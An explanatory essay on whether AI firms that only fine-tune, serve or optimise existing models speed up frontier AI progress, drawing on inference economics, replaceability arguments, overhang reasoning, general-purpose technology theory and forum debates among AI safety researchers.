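# Does a firm that only optimises published AI methods affect the pace of AI progress?

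## What the firm does and how AI capabilities advance

An applied firm is a company that builds on, tunes or runs existing artificial intelligence (AI) methods and models and publishes no new research. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable general AI models of its time. People who forecast AI disagree about whether applied firms change the pace of progress, meaning how fast the best available AI systems gain abilities. Some think an applied firm adds almost nothing, because it only uses what frontier developers have already made. Others think its spending, staff and data end up contributing to frontier development.

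The question came up among people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who were choosing a job or founding a company. *AI capabilities vs AI products*, a March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a phone app that counts calories from photographs of meals. Its makers would call themselves an AI company, yet they train no models. The post raises the questions of how far such companies increase AI capabilities and whether someone who expects disaster from AI may ethically found one. *Anonymous advice*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects eleven unnamed experts' widely differing views on taking jobs that advance AI. One expert told readers to look for a company that would neither advance the most capable AI nor publish. Another thought that applying machine learning to some real-world problem deserved less scrutiny than work on the efficiency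 of large models.

The ethical question depends on one's view of AI risk, but the size of the firm's effect on AI progress does not. An investor who wants faster progress and a campaigner who wants a pause both need to know how large that effect is.

### Three kinds of applied firm

The simplest kind of applied firm pays to use another company's model. The calorie app sends each photograph to a frontier developer's model, pays a small fee per request and shows the user the result. The firm itself writes the instructions for the model, builds the app and sells it. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, worked this way for years. Its agent, Fin, answers customers' questions on behalf of other businesses. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, Fin's main answering model was at first a version of OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0.

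A firm can instead download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and adapt, and fine-tune it by training it a little further on examples from one field. Intercom did this in March 2026 with a model it declined to name, training it on years of its own service records. The result, Apex 1.0, replaced Claude Sonnet. According to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Apex resolves 73.1% of customers' issues without a human, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at about a fifth of the cost. Intercom had expanded its AI team from about 6 researchers to 60 over three years.

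Fine-tuning can also be a small job. In an experiment described on Fin's research pages, training on 60,000 examples brought Qwen3 14B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to an answer rate of 63.4%, about the same as the 63.3% of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Intercom renamed the whole company Fin in May 2026. The following month Salesforce, a much larger software company, agreed to buy it for $3.6 billion, as ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports. Although it trains its own model, Intercom still describes itself as a very heavy customer of Anthropic, whose models do other jobs inside the Fin product and help Intercom's engineers write code.

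The remaining kind of firm sells cheaper inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Every answer uses paid chip time. AutoInference, a Toronto company with five staff and $8 million in funding, launched on 1 December 2026 with software that keeps adjusting how a customer's models run so that they use less chip time, according to BetaKit's *AutoInference launches with $8 million to get corporate AI costs under control*. Baseten does related work on a far larger scale, running, tuning and helping to train open-weight models for other companies on capacity from 20 cloud providers. Mint's *The $13 Billion AI Startup Betting on Cheaper Alternatives to OpenAI, Anthropic* put its valuation at $11 billion to $13 billion in June 2026.

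Most of the techniques are standard, and Kiely (2026) describes them for Baseten in *The efficient frontier of LLM inference*. Batching processes many requests at once. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer digits. Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to draft text that the large model checks. Disaggregation uses separate chips to read the request and write the answer. A firm is paid to fit these techniques to a particular model, chip and stream of requests.

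### Whether a method is new, and whether it is published

The phrase "only optimises published methods" conflates whether a firm's methods are new with whether the firm publishes its own work. The firm's effect on everyone else's progress depends on both.

A new method helps everybody if its inventors publish it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that in June 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an open-source technique that speeds up inference by 60 to 85 percent. Any competitor could adopt it, including frontier developers. The same article reports that OpenAI's engineers had more than halved the cost of serving ChatGPT visitors without accounts, using a new private method that nobody outside the company knew.

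Private methods still leak. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, researchers gossip and change employers, and outsiders reconstruct ideas from what developers reveal. Sometimes rivals start working on something just because they learn it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several other developers released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. So secrecy seems to delay rivals by months rather than create a lasting monopoly, at least for advances big enough to attract imitators.

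A firm may also publish an account of a known method, as Fin did with its Qwen experiment. This saves other applied firms some trial and error, but a frontier developer probably learns very little from it. Publishing can still affect the pace of progress, because a striking demonstration draws people and money into the field. One of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted objected to showing off exciting capabilities for this reason, even when no method is shared.

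A firm that only optimises published methods, and publishes nothing itself, gives other developers no new techniques. If it affects the frontier, it must do so through something else, such as money, people, data or competition. In practice, though, engineers who tune a known method for long enough will probably find some small trick that nobody has published, and that trick can leak.

### The inputs to capability

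The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces frontier progress to compute (computing power), algorithms and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also models what goes into making better algorithms, chiefly researchers and the chips they use for experiments.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which improves performance across a wide range of tasks. By early 2026, a frontier training run cost roughly $500 million in computing alone.

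Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If a developer needed 100 units of compute last year and needs 25 now, efficiency has risen fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on its basic measure of prediction error by a factor of 700. A developer can use such a gain to train the same model with less compute or a stronger model with the same chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore uses "effective compute", the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. At that rate, a method that made a frontier developer's training 1% more efficient would add the equivalent of a little over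 a day of ordinary progress.

That holds only if the trick works at frontier size. Earlier estimates put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the period's main innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold, even after adding others from the literature. Much of the rest appears only in large training runs. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor at one small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. Few applied firms have enough chips to test how their own tricks perform on larger models.

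Research compute means the chips a developer uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* found that final runs were also the smaller share of research compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Extra chips for experiments therefore advance the frontier only after somebody has found a better method and trained a model with it.

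Researchers design the experiments and judge the results. Hiring more of them helps less if they have to wait for chips, and nobody has established how far researchers and chips can substitute for each other. AI systems now do part of this work, which creates a feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues model.

The effects of better data and better algorithms are hard to separate, because a cleaner or better-chosen training set also lowers the compute needed to reach a given ability. Epoch AI suspects that data quality accounts for most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress. If so, new algorithms have contributed less than is usually assumed, and a company with unusual data may have a more valuable asset than a company with unusual code.

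| Input | Estimated recent growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | About 5x a year (Bengio and colleagues) |
| Research compute | No direct series; the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3x a year (Cunningham and colleagues) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2x to 6x a year (Bengio and colleagues); best guess 10x, plausible range 2x to 50x (Epoch AI) |
| Data | Training sets grow about 2.5x a year (Bengio and colleagues) |
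| Researchers | Total staff at frontier developers grew 2x to 3x a year, 2023–2025 (Cunningham and colleagues) |

The table leaves out money because money works by buying the things listed there. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An applied firm's fees can help pay for that compute. Its engineers can leave for a frontier developer, and its records of what users asked for and whether they got it can become training data.

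### The frontier, the spread of use and the difference one firm makes

An applied firm's most visible effect is on how many people use AI and what they use it for. Adoption is separate from the pace of progress, and it often trails advances by years. Bengio and colleagues report that programmers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release, whereas diagnostic systems that match human experts in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. A firm that halved the hospitals' wait would do a lot to spread AI without improving the best model.

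Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, similarly makes ability cheap and widely available, but it cannot directly advance the state of the art because the stronger model must already exist. Apex is less clear-cut because it beats the frontier models at settling customers' complaints, but a small gain at one job does not make the best general systems more capable. Wider use can still advance the frontier if users' payments reach a frontier developer and fund research, but that claim needs its own evidence.

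The answer also depends on whether the question is about one firm or all of them. *AI capabilities vs AI products* accepts that, other things being equal, more product companies mean better AI capabilities, but leaves open whether one founder should hold back. Suppose ten thousand applied firms together brought every advance forward by a year. An even share would be about 53 minutes each. Even that is the wrong figure for the founder's decision, because other firms would pick up the customers of one firm that closed, but no firm would be left to do so if all ten thousand closed.

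The founder needs to know the firm's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the firm and what would have happened without it. Suppose a firm makes a gross contribution of $1 million a year to Anthropic by paying for its models. If the firm's customers would otherwise have gone to a rival that paid Anthropic $800,000 to serve them, the counterfactual contribution is $200,000. The counterfactual contribution can also be negative. A company that moves its customers onto its own fine-tuned model, as Intercom did, may send frontier developers less money than the rival it displaced would have sent.

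A firm displaces people as well as payments. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical chain in which one founder takes calorie counting, so the next builds a fitness coach instead, which pushes somebody else into another line of business, until the last person takes a research job at OpenAI. But it adds that such chains take years, and that the rival would more likely build a calorie app anyway, lose after six months and go back to ordinary software work. If an equally good competitor would have appeared six months later, the firm's counterfactual effect is roughly six months' worth of whatever it does, however large its revenue becomes.

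## The case that the firm has little effect

A competitor ready to take an applied firm's place is one of several reasons to think that the firm barely affects the frontier. At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. The firm gives frontier developers no new technique.
2. If the firm did not exist, somebody else would soon do the same work.
3. The firm is tiny compared with total spending on AI.
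4. The firm makes AI better at one narrow job and does not remove the obstacles to more general AI.

If all this is true, the best AI systems would reach any given ability on almost the same date without the firm.

Refuting one premise does not defeat the argument, because the others still support the conclusion. If the firm's engineers do invent something and it leaks, the invention probably concerns one narrow job, and somebody else would probably have found it soon. For an ordinary firm, the claims about size and narrowness are true and the claim about techniques is very nearly true. The claim about replacement is true only in a weak form. It shows that the firm mostly changes the timing of advances, which is still an effect.

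### Who holds this view

Versions of this argument are common even among people who would like AI to slow down. In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote the top comment on a thread there called *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* He thinks almost all startups are good for the world, except the few that bet on building very powerful general AI or on using AI to speed up research and development. He did not think that Elicit, a tool that helps researchers find and summarise scientific papers, was bringing powerful AI much closer, though he was unsure whether its overall effect was good. He was happier about the image generator Midjourney and the song generator Suno, but conceded that such companies might draw investment into AI, which might make them harmful on balance.

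Another participant first condemned every for-profit company founded by safety-minded people, then narrowed the charge to companies building general frontier models. This person wrote that narrow AI companies with practically no chance of hastening artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can) were probably good. That view assumes such companies exist, which is the point in dispute. Someone else in the thread put Midjourney, Suno and the coding tools Replit and Cursor in a "neutral / debatable" group, because they apply AI to a specific problem without generally making it more capable.

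Similar judgments appear in career advice. Anonymous critics of Conjecture, an AI safety company, advised people not to work there. One alternative they suggested was a machine-learning job on an applied team at a big technology company. They considered such jobs close to neutral in their effect on AI capabilities.

Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours collection believes that nobody has a plan to stop AGI from destroying the world, but still pointed readers towards firms that neither advance the most capable AI nor publish. Expert 6 is less alarmed and asks whether a piece of work helps remove a plausible obstacle to AGI. The biggest category of such "AGI-bottleneck" work is making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. Most academic machine learning falls outside it. Expert 6 also thinks that a single project not aimed at AGI probably has very little effect compared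 with the many that are.

None of these people measured the effect, and most were answering a moral question about where to work or what kind of organisation to start. But several of them are quick to object to anything that speeds up AI, so their general lack of objection to applied firms is some evidence that such firms have little effect.

### Techniques, size and narrow uses

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, is evidence against the claim that applied products produce no new techniques. People around the game were among the first to notice that the model solved problems better when it wrote out its reasoning step by step, a technique now called chain-of-thought prompting. Conjecture staff wrote in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post from early 2023, that the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle and that the delay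 drastically slowed progress. If they are right, a product company could have sped up the field by advertising what its users had found.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts this. He writes in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people discovered the trick independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He thinks the trick failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. In a reply to the Conjecture post, he estimated that the delay had almost no effect. He also doubted at the time that training models to use chains of thought had added much. o1 and its imitators have since shown how valuable the approach can be, but more publicity in 2021 would not necessarily have produced those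 models any earlier. The people around AI Dungeon seem to have made a real discovery that others were making too.

A firm that keeps its techniques secret may still make AI companies look profitable enough to encourage more people to start one. Expert 5 also objects to this effect. Founders did not need to read Fin's research to know what Salesforce had agreed to pay for the company.

The claim about size is easier to defend. All of AutoInference's $8 million in funding would pay for about two hours of Anthropic's computing at its recent rate of spending. Christiano gives a more general reason to be wary of claims of large effects. The pace of progress depends on researchers, chips, money, ideas and commercial demand, among other things, and they cannot each explain most of it. He complains that people who worry about a particular speed-up tend to name causes that together explain far more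 than 100% of the variation.

He made the same complaint in the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), an essay defending his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. One commenter correctly replied that counterfactual effects need not add up to 100%, because if a company could not have existed without both of its founders, each is responsible for all of it. But this only helps a critic who can show that some applied firm was indispensable, and a five-person company selling cheaper inference probably is not. Baseten, valued at $11 billion or more, is no longer tiny, so for the largest firms the argument has to rely on its other premises.

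Whether narrow work has wider effects depends on the job. Teaching a model to settle customers' complaints doesn't show anyone how to train a better general model. Making inference cheaper is more likely to have wider effects. Expert 6's list of bottleneck work includes training with lower-precision numbers, which is related to the quantization that inference firms use. Developers also train reasoning models by having them generate huge numbers of answers, so cheaper inference can make training cheaper. But expert 6 gives less weight to improvements that suit only today's hardware, software or models, which make up most of what customers pay an inference firm for. Coding tools are the hardest case. AI researchers write a lot of code, so a company that sells them a better coding tool may fall under Habryka's exception for companies that speed up research, even though the other commenter grouped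 Cursor with a song generator.

In the debate under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Habryka guessed that a dollar invested in AI applications speeds up progress about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on outright AGI research, though he said he was hugely uncertain about the figure. If that is roughly right, applications still speed up progress, and how much they do depends on how much money goes into them.

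### Whether somebody else would have done it anyway

The argument from replaceability, the extent to which others would soon have done the same thing anyway, is familiar to people who choose careers for the good they can do. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired somebody else, who would have saved many of the same patients. The surgeon's choice of career therefore saves fewer than 100 additional lives.

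80,000 Hours popularised this reasoning and early on sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect was typically near zero. It also used the idea as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It withdrew the strong version, with an apology, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The argument shows only that a worker's true effect is smaller than the visible one. Even if it is half the size, a job that appears to do great harm still does a lot of harm. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and the runner-up may be much worse than the person hired. A runner-up who isn't hired also does something else, which has its own effects.

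These reasons are weaker for most applied firms than for surgeons. Many founders would like to build a calorie app, so someone would soon fill a gap in that market. The best firm may also not be far ahead of the next one. Apex was only two percentage points ahead of two general models that any competitor could have rented. A firm that does something unusual with unusual data is harder to replace.

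Even a perfectly replaceable firm can bring forward the advances that depend on its discoveries, though. Suppose that in January 2027 an applied firm finds a cheaper way to run long tasks, and engineers take the method to a frontier developer. Without the firm, a rival would have found it in July. The developer uses the method to build its next model, which it releases in December 2027 instead of June 2028. It then uses that model to help build the following one, which also arrives six months early.

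An early discovery speeds up frontier progress only if that progress was being held up by the lack of it. If the next model could not start training until a data centre opened in January 2028, finding the trick early would not make training start any sooner. Frontier progress usually depends on several things at once, and a minor cost saving is rarely the last to arrive. An applied firm's early discovery will therefore tend to bring the frontier forward by much less than six months.

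The Conjecture writers object that small gains grow. They draw progress as an exponential curve, raise it slightly near the start, and show the raised curve reaching lethal AI much sooner. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the increase in their graph is large. He said it brings lethal AI forward by a third to a half of the time remaining, so it equals everything the rest of the field would have achieved in that period. Another commenter calculated that the increase was a doubling.

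Shah's general point follows from a simple growth model. If ability C grows in proportion to itself (dC/dt = kC), a one-off gain that multiplies C by 1 + g brings every later milestone forward by ln(1 + g)/k, which is the time the field would have needed to make the same gain without help. If ability doubles every year, a 1% gain brings a milestone forward by about five days, whether it is one year away or twenty. The difference between ability with and without the gain keeps growing, but the dates stay five days apart. If a rival would have found the same 1% six months later, the five-day difference disappears once the rival catches up, apart from the effect of whatever people built in the meantime.

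Conjecture replied that if, for example, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and that sum grows by 20% a year, it becomes far more than $2 billion in ten years. That is correct, as it would reach about $12 billion. But suppose total investment starts at $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year. The extra money then puts spending about 40 days ahead of schedule in the first year and still about 40 days ahead in the tenth. For the lead to grow, the early push would have to raise the growth rate, for instance by attracting investors who would otherwise never have come. That could happen, but the exponential growth in the example isn't evidence that it does.

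Even for famous work, it is hard to establish how soon someone else would have done it. Christiano argues that somebody would have developed RLHF, because the need for something like it became more obvious as models improved. The Conjecture writers answer that few researchers worked at the cutting edge and that, before ChatGPT, the market put little pressure on them to find every improvement. Habryka points out that when ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic was the only other leading lab with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

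In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved alarmingly, and outsiders guessed that the company had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the nearest substitute for RLHF was much worse, while Christiano thought Microsoft had just done a poor job. Nobody in the debate knew how Microsoft had trained the system, so the episode was weak evidence for either view.

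Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano replied that this figure needed a huge correction for replaceability, and that it made more sense to ask how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Christiano thought that RLHF and his other work on language models at OpenAI might have brought AGI forward by a few days in total.

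These guesses concern the fastest-growing consumer product up to that time and a method that the whole industry adopted, so an ordinary applied firm should have a far smaller effect. But Christiano attributes most of ChatGPT's impact to its being easy to use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good the underlying models already were. Applied firms do this kind of product work, and occasionally it may prompt the whole industry to spend more. In that case, the fact that a replacement would have arrived a year later is a weak reason to discount the firm's effect.

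### Whether progress now slows progress later

Christiano also argues that using up an overhang now leaves less of it for later. An overhang is unused room for rapid gains, such as money that investors have not yet spent or abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of an existing model. If he is right, even work that nobody else was about to do would have a smaller effect.

In 2023 Christiano applied this to agents, systems that let a language model carry out a task in many steps. Companies were spending billions on larger models. He reasoned that if they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, then small investments would produce a big jump whenever companies made them. Anyone improving agents in 2023 was making gains that somebody would have made later. Christiano guessed that each day gained this way would mean half a day less progress later, and he was open to any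 figure between zero and 0.9 days. He included the specialised work of making a product valuable in one field, so the argument covers applied firms directly.

Spending can work the same way. If developers buy every available AI chip this year, they can train bigger models next year. The next boost has to wait until TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes more chips, and the one after that until it builds new factories. Expert 6 makes a similar point about a "spending overhang", saying that spending more on training now could slow spending growth around the time AGI arrives.

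Christiano also thinks an extra day is worth about twice as much when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers and governments will do more useful work then. So losing a day now and getting half a day back later could break even. This is a reason to mind the speed-up less, but it doesn't make the speed-up smaller. Someone who welcomes faster AI could accept the half-day estimate and reject the rest of his argument.

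The Conjecture writers reply that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. Shah found this puzzling, since Christiano agrees with it and his claim is about what happens afterwards. Another commenter made the better objection that closing an overhang early is harmless only if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it early changes nothing afterwards. The second condition requires that the demonstrations impress no investors and that researchers learn nothing from having the better system for longer. A successful product usually fails this condition because it impresses investors.

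A little evidence suggests that progress does not slow down after a leap. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how technologies advance, described an unpublished comparison of two models of progress. In the first, progress follows an underlying trend, so a leap now does not change where things are expected to stand in ten years. In the second, advances arrive at random and add up, so a leap brings every later goal closer. The group's data on AI and other technologies fitted the second model better, and large advances seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. The researcher stressed that the dataset was small and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. The surge of spending after ChatGPT has not led to a lull so far either, although chips or money could still run short.

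Christiano notes that the give-back varies by area. It must average zero across all kinds of progress, since bringing everything forward by a day brings the end forward by exactly a day. It is high in neglected areas, where later money would have found easy gains, and it can be negative in areas that already get a lot of investment. Agents were fairly neglected in early 2023 but are now a main business of the frontier developers, so the give-back for a firm that tunes agents today is probably less than half. Christiano thinks that a day gained through more or better computing hardware brings powerful AI forward by well over a day. By his reasoning, an applied firm has a larger effect if its fees help pay for new chip factories.

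## The case that the firm speeds progress

People who think applied firms speed progress argue that these firms increase demand for AI, even if an ordinary one invents nothing. A useful product brings in customers who would not otherwise have paid for AI. If those customers would pay more for a product built on a better model, then a better model is worth more to its developer. The developer hires researchers and buys chips to build that model before its competitors do, and the model arrives sooner.

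This can start before the firm has paid much in fees. Frontier developers raise money against the revenue they expect, so several successful applications may persuade investors to fund a larger training run years before revenue from those applications could have covered its cost. But any of these steps can fail. For example, the customers may have come from another AI product, or the developer may be unable to get more chips.

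### The economics of shared inventions

Economists worked out a version of this argument long before anyone was selling language models. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, studied inventions such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. A general-purpose technology, in their sense, has uses in many industries and keeps improving for a long time. It also makes its users' own research more productive, and they call this property "innovational complementarity". (They shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the GPT in ChatGPT.)

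Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower installed in American factories around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. They saved money on power and let owners put each machine wherever it was most useful. In a steam-driven factory, machines had to stand near the belts and shafts that drove them. Owners could not have redesigned factories that way without small electric motors, and the new designs gave them another reason to buy motors.

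Bresnahan and Trajtenberg turn this into a model with one supplier and many industries that buy from it. Let z be the quality of the supplier's technology and w its price. Let T be the level that one industry has reached in its own technology. The industry earns π(w, z, T) and spends C(T) on reaching that level, so it chooses T to maximise

π(w, z, T) − C(T).

Complementarity means that ∂²π/∂z∂T is positive: an extra dollar of the industry's own research earns more when z is higher. The supplier chooses z and w to maximise

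(w − c) × (total purchases) − K(z),

where c is the cost of making one unit and K(z) is the cost of reaching quality z. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that the complementarity carries over to purchases, so that a rise in z adds more to sales when the buyers' own technology is further along. Each side's best choice then rises with the other's. An industry that improves its product gives the supplier a reason to raise z, and the higher z gives every industry a reason to improve its product again.

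In AI, the supplier is the frontier developer and the buyers are applied firms. A firm that fits a known method to its customers' needs raises T, since the model does not require the method to be new.

When the supplier decides how much to improve its technology, it considers its own profit but not the benefit that buyers keep. Likewise, when an industry decides how much to invest, it ignores the extra profit its investment brings the supplier and the better technology that other industries get once the supplier responds. As a result, both sides invest less than would maximise their combined gains, and fewer industries adopt the technology. The proof assumes that the supplier's share of the gains does not grow as quality rises, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg find plausible but do not prove.

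Changing the price does not solve the problem. If the supplier sells at cost, buyers have the right incentive to innovate but the supplier has none. If the supplier could charge every buyer the full value of the technology, buyers would have no reason to innovate. Long-term contracts and early information about each other's plans can help. In the early 1990s, PC makers knew roughly when Intel's next processor would arrive and how fast it would be, so they could do some of their design work in advance. An AI founder who expects next year's model to handle longer tasks can do the same, and the customers will be ready when the model comes out.

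"Too little" investment here means too little judged by the profits and consumer benefits in the model. Someone who fears advanced AI may welcome the shortfall. An applied firm's effect on the developer does not appear in the firm's own accounts, so a founder cannot use them to judge its size. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give an equation that could be used to estimate this feedback from industry data, but they leave the estimation for later.

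### An example with two companies

Suppose a developer supplies a model to one firm, which sells a customer-service agent, and the two companies split the firm's sales equally. The developer could improve the model, and the firm could tune the agent. Yearly sales depend on who does what:

| | Sales | Each company's half |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, untuned agent | $10 million | $5 million |
| Better model, untuned agent | $14 million | $7 million |
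| Old model, tuned agent | $14 million | $7 million |
| Better model, tuned agent | $24 million | $12 million |

Tuning the agent would cost the firm $6 million. With a better model, tuning would add $10 million to sales, but half of that would go to the developer, so the firm would not tune. Improving the model would cost the developer $4 million and, without tuning, would raise its half of sales by only $2 million, so the developer does not improve it. Each company earns $5 million. If both had invested, the developer would have made $8 million after costs and the firm $6 million.

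Now suppose someone publishes a tuning method that cuts the firm's cost to $1 million. Tuning is worthwhile even with the old model, because it raises the firm's half from $5 million to $7 million. Once the tuned agent is on sale, a better model would raise the developer's half from $7 million to $12 million, so the developer spends the $4 million to build it. The firm has only applied a published method, but doing so has led the developer to improve its model.

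An argument about one supplier and one customer may not apply well to a market with thousands of customers. In a market of a hundred identical firms, a better model might cost the developer $400 million. If the developer gains $2 million from each untuned firm and $5 million from each tuned one, the improvement pays only if at least 67 firms tune. One firm's decision then matters only if exactly 66 of the others tune. A founder with no idea how many others will tune has roughly a 1% chance of making the difference, so the firm's expected effect is an equal share of the total. Real developers can also adjust their budgets gradually, in which case each firm has a small effect instead of a small chance of a large one. Either way, the argument for the sector implies that one ordinary firm has a very small effect, and replaceability makes it smaller still.

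An applied firm could speed progress by itself if it had a lot of money and needed abilities that no current model has, but a calorie app that works well enough on last year's model could not. Such a firm would resemble the large early buyers of microelectronics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg discuss the common claim that the US Defense Department "built" much of the American microelectronics industry in the 1950s and 1960s. The department would pay a lot for components well beyond what anyone could yet make, and it took on some of the risk by promising to buy them. Large private customers, such as IBM and the Bell telephone system, also contributed directly.

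Tuning can also substitute for a better model. Suppose, in the same example, that tuning helps so much that the firm sells $22 million on the old model. A better model would then add only $1 million to the developer's half, less than if the firm had never tuned. Intercom's Apex, which replaced Claude, seems to be a similar case. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg exclude such cases by assumption, so their result applies to an applied firm only if its work leaves customers wanting more from the next model. That seems more likely for coding tools such as Cursor, whose users keep giving them harder tasks, than for software that answers routine refund questions.

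### Making existing models easier to use

The best-known example of demand speeding up AI is ChatGPT. It came up in the comments on a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as possible. The post urged readers to launch AI startups, and its author later retracted it. One commenter accepted that the author's own startup would not noticeably speed up AI, but worried that some other startups might become another OpenAI, or another Adept, which was building AI agents to operate software. Even a firm that never tried to make models smarter might make them much more useful with relatively little work.

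The commenter cited OpenAI's history as evidence. GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed, and people found it hard to steer. OpenAI then used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version that followed instructions, and later released ChatGPT. The commenter argued that if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-3, fewer people would have adopted language models and there would have been less interest in improving them, at least for a while. Kahn (2022) had made a similar point about customers in *Fortune* when InstructGPT came out. He thought that once a model performs well enough, most businesses care about whether it is safe and trustworthy, and that academic benchmarks may be a poor guide to what they want. This was a journalist's judgment, but it is plausible that a better-behaved model can sell better than a more capable one.

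The startup post's author agreed that AI startups would have such effects but did not expect them to be very large. Even a startup that came to be worth $10 billion seemed unlikely to bring powerful AI forward by more than a few weeks. Another critic thought the figure could be months or years, and gave startups a large chance of speeding up AI a little and a small chance of speeding it up a lot. Getting the most out of existing models, and building software that they can easily operate, would let a less advanced model do tasks that would otherwise need a more advanced one. Investors and staff might also push a successful startup to become a frontier developer itself.

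Much of the gap between these guesses comes from unusual cases. A firm that becomes a frontier developer is no longer an applied firm, so its later work is weak evidence of what applied firms do. But a founder deciding whether to start an applied firm should still account for the chance that it will become a frontier developer.

ChatGPT is an awkward precedent for an applied firm because a frontier developer made it. Whether an applied firm could have had the same effect depends partly on why people liked it. One commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credited the free, convenient chat window and guessed that a model trained with cruder methods would have impressed journalists and investors about as much. Another disagreed, having run small Turing tests on an earlier GPT-3 model with unimpressive results, whereas ChatGPT seemed much better at dialogue on the day it came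 out. Any firm renting OpenAI's models could have built the chat window, but if the training made the difference, an outside firm would have needed a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

Other companies' experience suggests that a good model was not enough. According to Christiano, Anthropic had trained an assistant very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out, and kept it for research with almost no publicity. Jasper, which sold a writing tool built on OpenAI's models, is a closer match for an applied firm. Habryka thought ChatGPT had a huge effect on investment but doubted that Jasper had made much difference, because it had far fewer users.

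OpenAI also had advantages that a customer of OpenAI would have lacked. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. OpenAI was paying for the computing, and a small firm that owed it a fee for every answer would have struggled to give the product away on that scale. Habryka thought much of the effect came from an arms race between Google and OpenAI's investor Microsoft. A popular app from a company with no model of its own would probably have alarmed Google less.

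Even for ChatGPT, the estimated size of the effect depends on the figure used for total AI investment. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his estimate of an extra $10 billion was a rise of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that a rise of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend more like $50 billion, which would make an extra $10 billion a 20% rise. The participants did not agree on how to measure AI investment, so their estimates in weeks are very rough.

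### Profits that other people can see

A profitable applied firm can also speed progress by showing investors that people will pay for what current models can do. Investors may respond by funding imitators, which then become customers of the frontier developers, or by funding the developers directly. The thread *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* includes a broader claim its original poster had heard, that any AI startup is bad because it increases AI investment and so brings powerful AI closer. That can't be true of every startup, since one that fails publicly may put investors off.

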